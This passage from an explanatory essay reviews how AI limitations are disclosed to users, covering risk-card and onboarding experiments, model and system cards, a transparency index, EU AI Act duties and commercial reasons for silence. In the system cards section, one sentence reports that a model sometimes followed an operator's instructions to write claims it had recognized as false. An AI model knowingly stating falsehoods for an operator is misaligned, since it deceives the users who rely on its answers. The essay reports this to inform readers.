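|---|---|---|
| Risk cards instead of the usual notice | −0.45 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Health risks instead of general risks | −0.26 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Adding an account of how models work | −0.21 (borderline) | −0.06 (not significant) |

Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.13 with the usual notice and 2.73 with the cards. The researchers had expected the cards to make people more confident about when to use a language model, but confidence stayed about the same. The cards shifted people's preferences toward ordinary web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition. People preferred the language model for company when lonely, whatever they had read.

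Participants' written comments may explain why their confidence didn't rise. Many wrote that people should verify important information, but few mentioned what they would check or how. Some misunderstood the examples. One person took a privacy example to mean that the AI could look up a real patient's medical records. Others doubted that the examples applied to them. One paid $20 a month for ChatGPT and thought this explained its better answers.

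The results depended on how much people already knew about AI, which the researchers measured with two multiple-choice questions, including one on how a language model generates text. Among people who saw only the usual notice, those who knew least trusted the models most and were surest of when to use them. The cards also lowered trust most among those who knew least. People who knew more lost less trust, and their confidence about when to use the models was higher with the cards than without. Perhaps they could work out which of their own questions a general risk affected. The cards on how models work were meant to supply that understanding, but a few minutes' reading evidently wasn't enough.

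The cards also lowered confidence among people who dislike demanding mental work. This finding and the one about knowledge and trust are fairly weak, because the researchers ran at least ten such comparisons and would expect an occasional false positive. The link between knowledge and confidence remains statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as a way to correct misplaced trust, because they brought the views of people who knew little closer to those of people who knew more. That is plausible, but the study didn't test whether anyone made better decisions. Participants didn't have to judge whether an answer was right, and the trust questionnaire also asked whether they would give a chatbot their name and address. It also isn't obvious that confidence should have risen, since someone who is very sure of when to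 use a language model without knowing how one works should probably be less sure.

The study also had no group without any warning, so it can't show whether the usual notice has any effect at all.

### Setting expectations before first use

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested three ways of preparing people before they tried a new tool: a gauge showing 50% accuracy, a set of example sentences with the tool's decisions, and a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections. The tool highlighted meeting requests in emails, and the researchers had set it to be right only half the time.

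In a first experiment with 116 people, those who saw the gauge expected the tool to be about 12 percentage points less accurate than the others did. They still expected it to be right more than half the time, although they had just read that it would be right no more than half the time.

In the second experiment, 325 people used the tool to deal with 20 emails. One version raised eight false alarms and missed two meeting requests, and the other raised two false alarms and missed eight requests. People rated the version with more false alarms as 13 points more accurate, although both were right on ten emails. The researchers think this is because ignoring a mistaken highlight is easier than noticing a missed request and scheduling the meeting by hand.

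Preparing people raised their acceptance of the version that missed requests from 4.56 to 5.23 on a seven-point scale. It made no significant difference for the other version, which people liked anyway, and it didn't improve how accurately they handled the emails. Of the three methods, the slider had the clearest effect, although only 18 people used it by itself with the version that missed requests. The researchers had set the tool's errors in advance, so moving the slider apparently didn't change them.

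In the experiment, warning people that the tool made mistakes did not significantly reduce acceptance of either version, which weakens one commercial argument against such warnings. But acceptance is an odd measure of success for a tool that is wrong half the time, since a user who understood it might sensibly switch it off.

In a chapter on mental models, Google's design guidance likewise advises explaining a product's limitations when someone first uses it, and ideally in the advertising. Its template for the introduction includes a sentence that begins "Right now, it's not able to" and ends with the main limitation. The chapter also warns against inviting comparisons with people. For example, users may expect "automatic photo tagging" to find every picture of a friend, as a person would, when the software misses those that show her from behind. The chapter suggests introducing a feature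 again when it changes noticeably.

The guidance draws on dozens of internal studies whose details Google has not published, so outsiders can't check how well the advice works. The template has room for one main limitation, which may be enough for photo tagging but not for a language model whose competence varies across thousands of tasks. Google also acknowledges that people sometimes skip introductions because they are eager to start. Even in a paid experiment, Kocielnik's participants spent an average of only 15 seconds on their introductions.

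### Model cards and system cards

A published document can hold far more information than an opening screen can. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents in which developers describe a model's intended uses, its data and its test results, with separate results for different groups or conditions. A model card for the bird program could give its accuracy for each species in each season, if the developers had tested it that way.

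Developers often leave out the part of the documentation that users most need. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that developers had filled in the section on bias, risks and limitations in only 17.4% of model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* that requiring disclosure does not make it useful or understandable, and that experts and ordinary users need different levels of detail.

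Even a complete model card covers only the questions its writers chose. A user who wants to know about something else, such as cardinals in winter, can't ask it. Phillips and colleagues contrast such fixed explanations with interactive ones, which let people ask their own questions.

The leading laboratories now publish system cards, which are usually much longer and cover dangerous capabilities and misbehavior as well as accuracy. A patient reader of Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could learn, for example, that the model sometimes followed a service operator's instructions to write claims it had recognized as false. This warning is useful to ordinary users because the model may be less reliable inside another company's product, and they would have trouble discovering this themselves.

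The same reader would learn much less about weak subjects from the card's main score for factual knowledge. That is a single score of 0.57 for 41 topics, so a nurse could not tell from it whether medicine is one of the model's better topics. The score also doesn't show how often the model's answers are wrong, because models that decline to answer at very different rates can have the same score. The model also had to answer without searching, so the score is a poor guide to a chatbot that looks things up.

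Such a score helps a company choosing between models, because the company can compare competitors and then run its own tests. Its customers will benefit only if it tells them what it finds.

### What companies disclose about training data

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main model and its use. The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the drop probably comes from a harder test, since 55 of the 100 items were new and only 9 were unchanged. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for a description as vague as "text generation". But some companies did disclose less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model at the time.

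Training data was among the topics companies were most secretive about. The index has 34 items on the resources used to build a model, including its data, and the median company disclosed 6 of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each disclosed at most 3, and Mistral and Midjourney disclosed none. Two of the items cover the languages and subject areas in the data. A Wolof speaker would need the language information to judge how little of the training text was in Wolof.

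No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test the model. This affects claims about limits, because a model trained on the test questions can score well in an area where it is weak.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, so a company can disclose nearly all of this if it wants to. But the index measures only whether information is public, not whether it is understandable or reaches users, so IBM's customers may know no more about where its model makes mistakes than other companies' customers know about theirs.

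### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires some of this disclosure. Three of its articles are especially relevant.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Give the organizations that use the system instructions that state its capabilities and limitations |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations |
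| 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Publish a summary of the training content, and give documentation to companies that build on the model |

High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the accuracy to expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe the system's performance for particular groups of people. If a provider knew that its loan software often misjudged self-employed applicants, the bank should learn this from the instructions. The applicants themselves might not find out, because the instructions are for the bank. A provider that had never tested the software on self-employed people would have little to report about how well it works for them.

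Article 14 requires that the people who supervise the system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override its output. Another article requires the organization to choose supervisors with the necessary competence and training. Together these rules come close to requiring onboarding. But the Act sets no test of whether supervisors understand the limits, and in the experiments on onboarding, even carefully designed lessons had modest effects.

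Article 53 offers limited help with training gaps. The Act presents the public summary mainly as a way for copyright holders and others to protect their rights, so providers use the official template to describe large datasets and the websites that supplied the most text. A list of websites does not show which subjects the data barely covers. Providers must also give companies that build on the model documentation that helps them understand its capabilities and limitations, but they don't have to publish it.

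Someone who asks a general chatbot about a rash therefore gets little from these articles. The chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, because its provider doesn't offer it for diagnosis. The documentation about its limits goes to other companies, and this person will probably see only the notice that AI can make mistakes.

The duties also start at different times. Article 53 has applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine providers under it since August 2026. Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Whether a provider already owes its customers the instructions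 depends on the outcome of that proposal.

*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, scored how well developers had documented 39 models, using 21 questions based on the Act's documentation requirements. The average was 26.9 out of 42. The highest score, 38, went to Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose developers designed it with the Act in mind, so planning for the rules from the start seems to help.

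Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than the rest. But most of the difference came from information such as usage policies, not from information about training data.

### Reasons for saying little

Developers have some good reasons to withhold information. Phillips and colleagues warn that describing a system's limits can expose its inner workings, especially if someone combines the description with other explanations. Mei and colleagues add that attackers can use the same information. For example, thieves could benefit if a bank announced which kinds of fraud its software tends to miss.

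These arguments support keeping only some things secret. A full list of training sources could help a competitor copy a model. But the traffic-light card's figure of 62% accuracy on pictures with one to four lights is only a test result, which any customer with enough labeled pictures could have measured. For security risks, Article 13 offers a sensible compromise, because the people who operate the fraud software can learn its weak spots without those being revealed to the public.

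Commercial incentives probably explain more of the silence. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the transparency index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers before they buy. But one company that declined to take part argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies serving businesses. The number of companies that submitted their own reports fell from 14 in 2024 to 7 in 2025.

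Another objection is that people stop paying attention to warnings. Phillips and colleagues mention this "cry-wolf" effect in connection with weather alerts, and Mei and colleagues note that too much detail can overwhelm users and lower their trust. This objection is a strong argument against long documents and constant notices, but it also applies to targeted warnings. In the example of the chatbot with 1,000 answers, three out of four warnings appeared with a correct answer. If a newer model made a tenth as many errors in the same weak area, 39 out of 40 warnings would appear with a correct answer.

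People are more likely to tolerate a false alarm if responding to it is easy. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers that found frightening messages generally worked, but worked better when they also helped people see how to respond. A chatbot's warning about drug doses could therefore tell people to compare the number with the leaflet in the box. This check takes a minute and is worth doing even if most of the doses are right.
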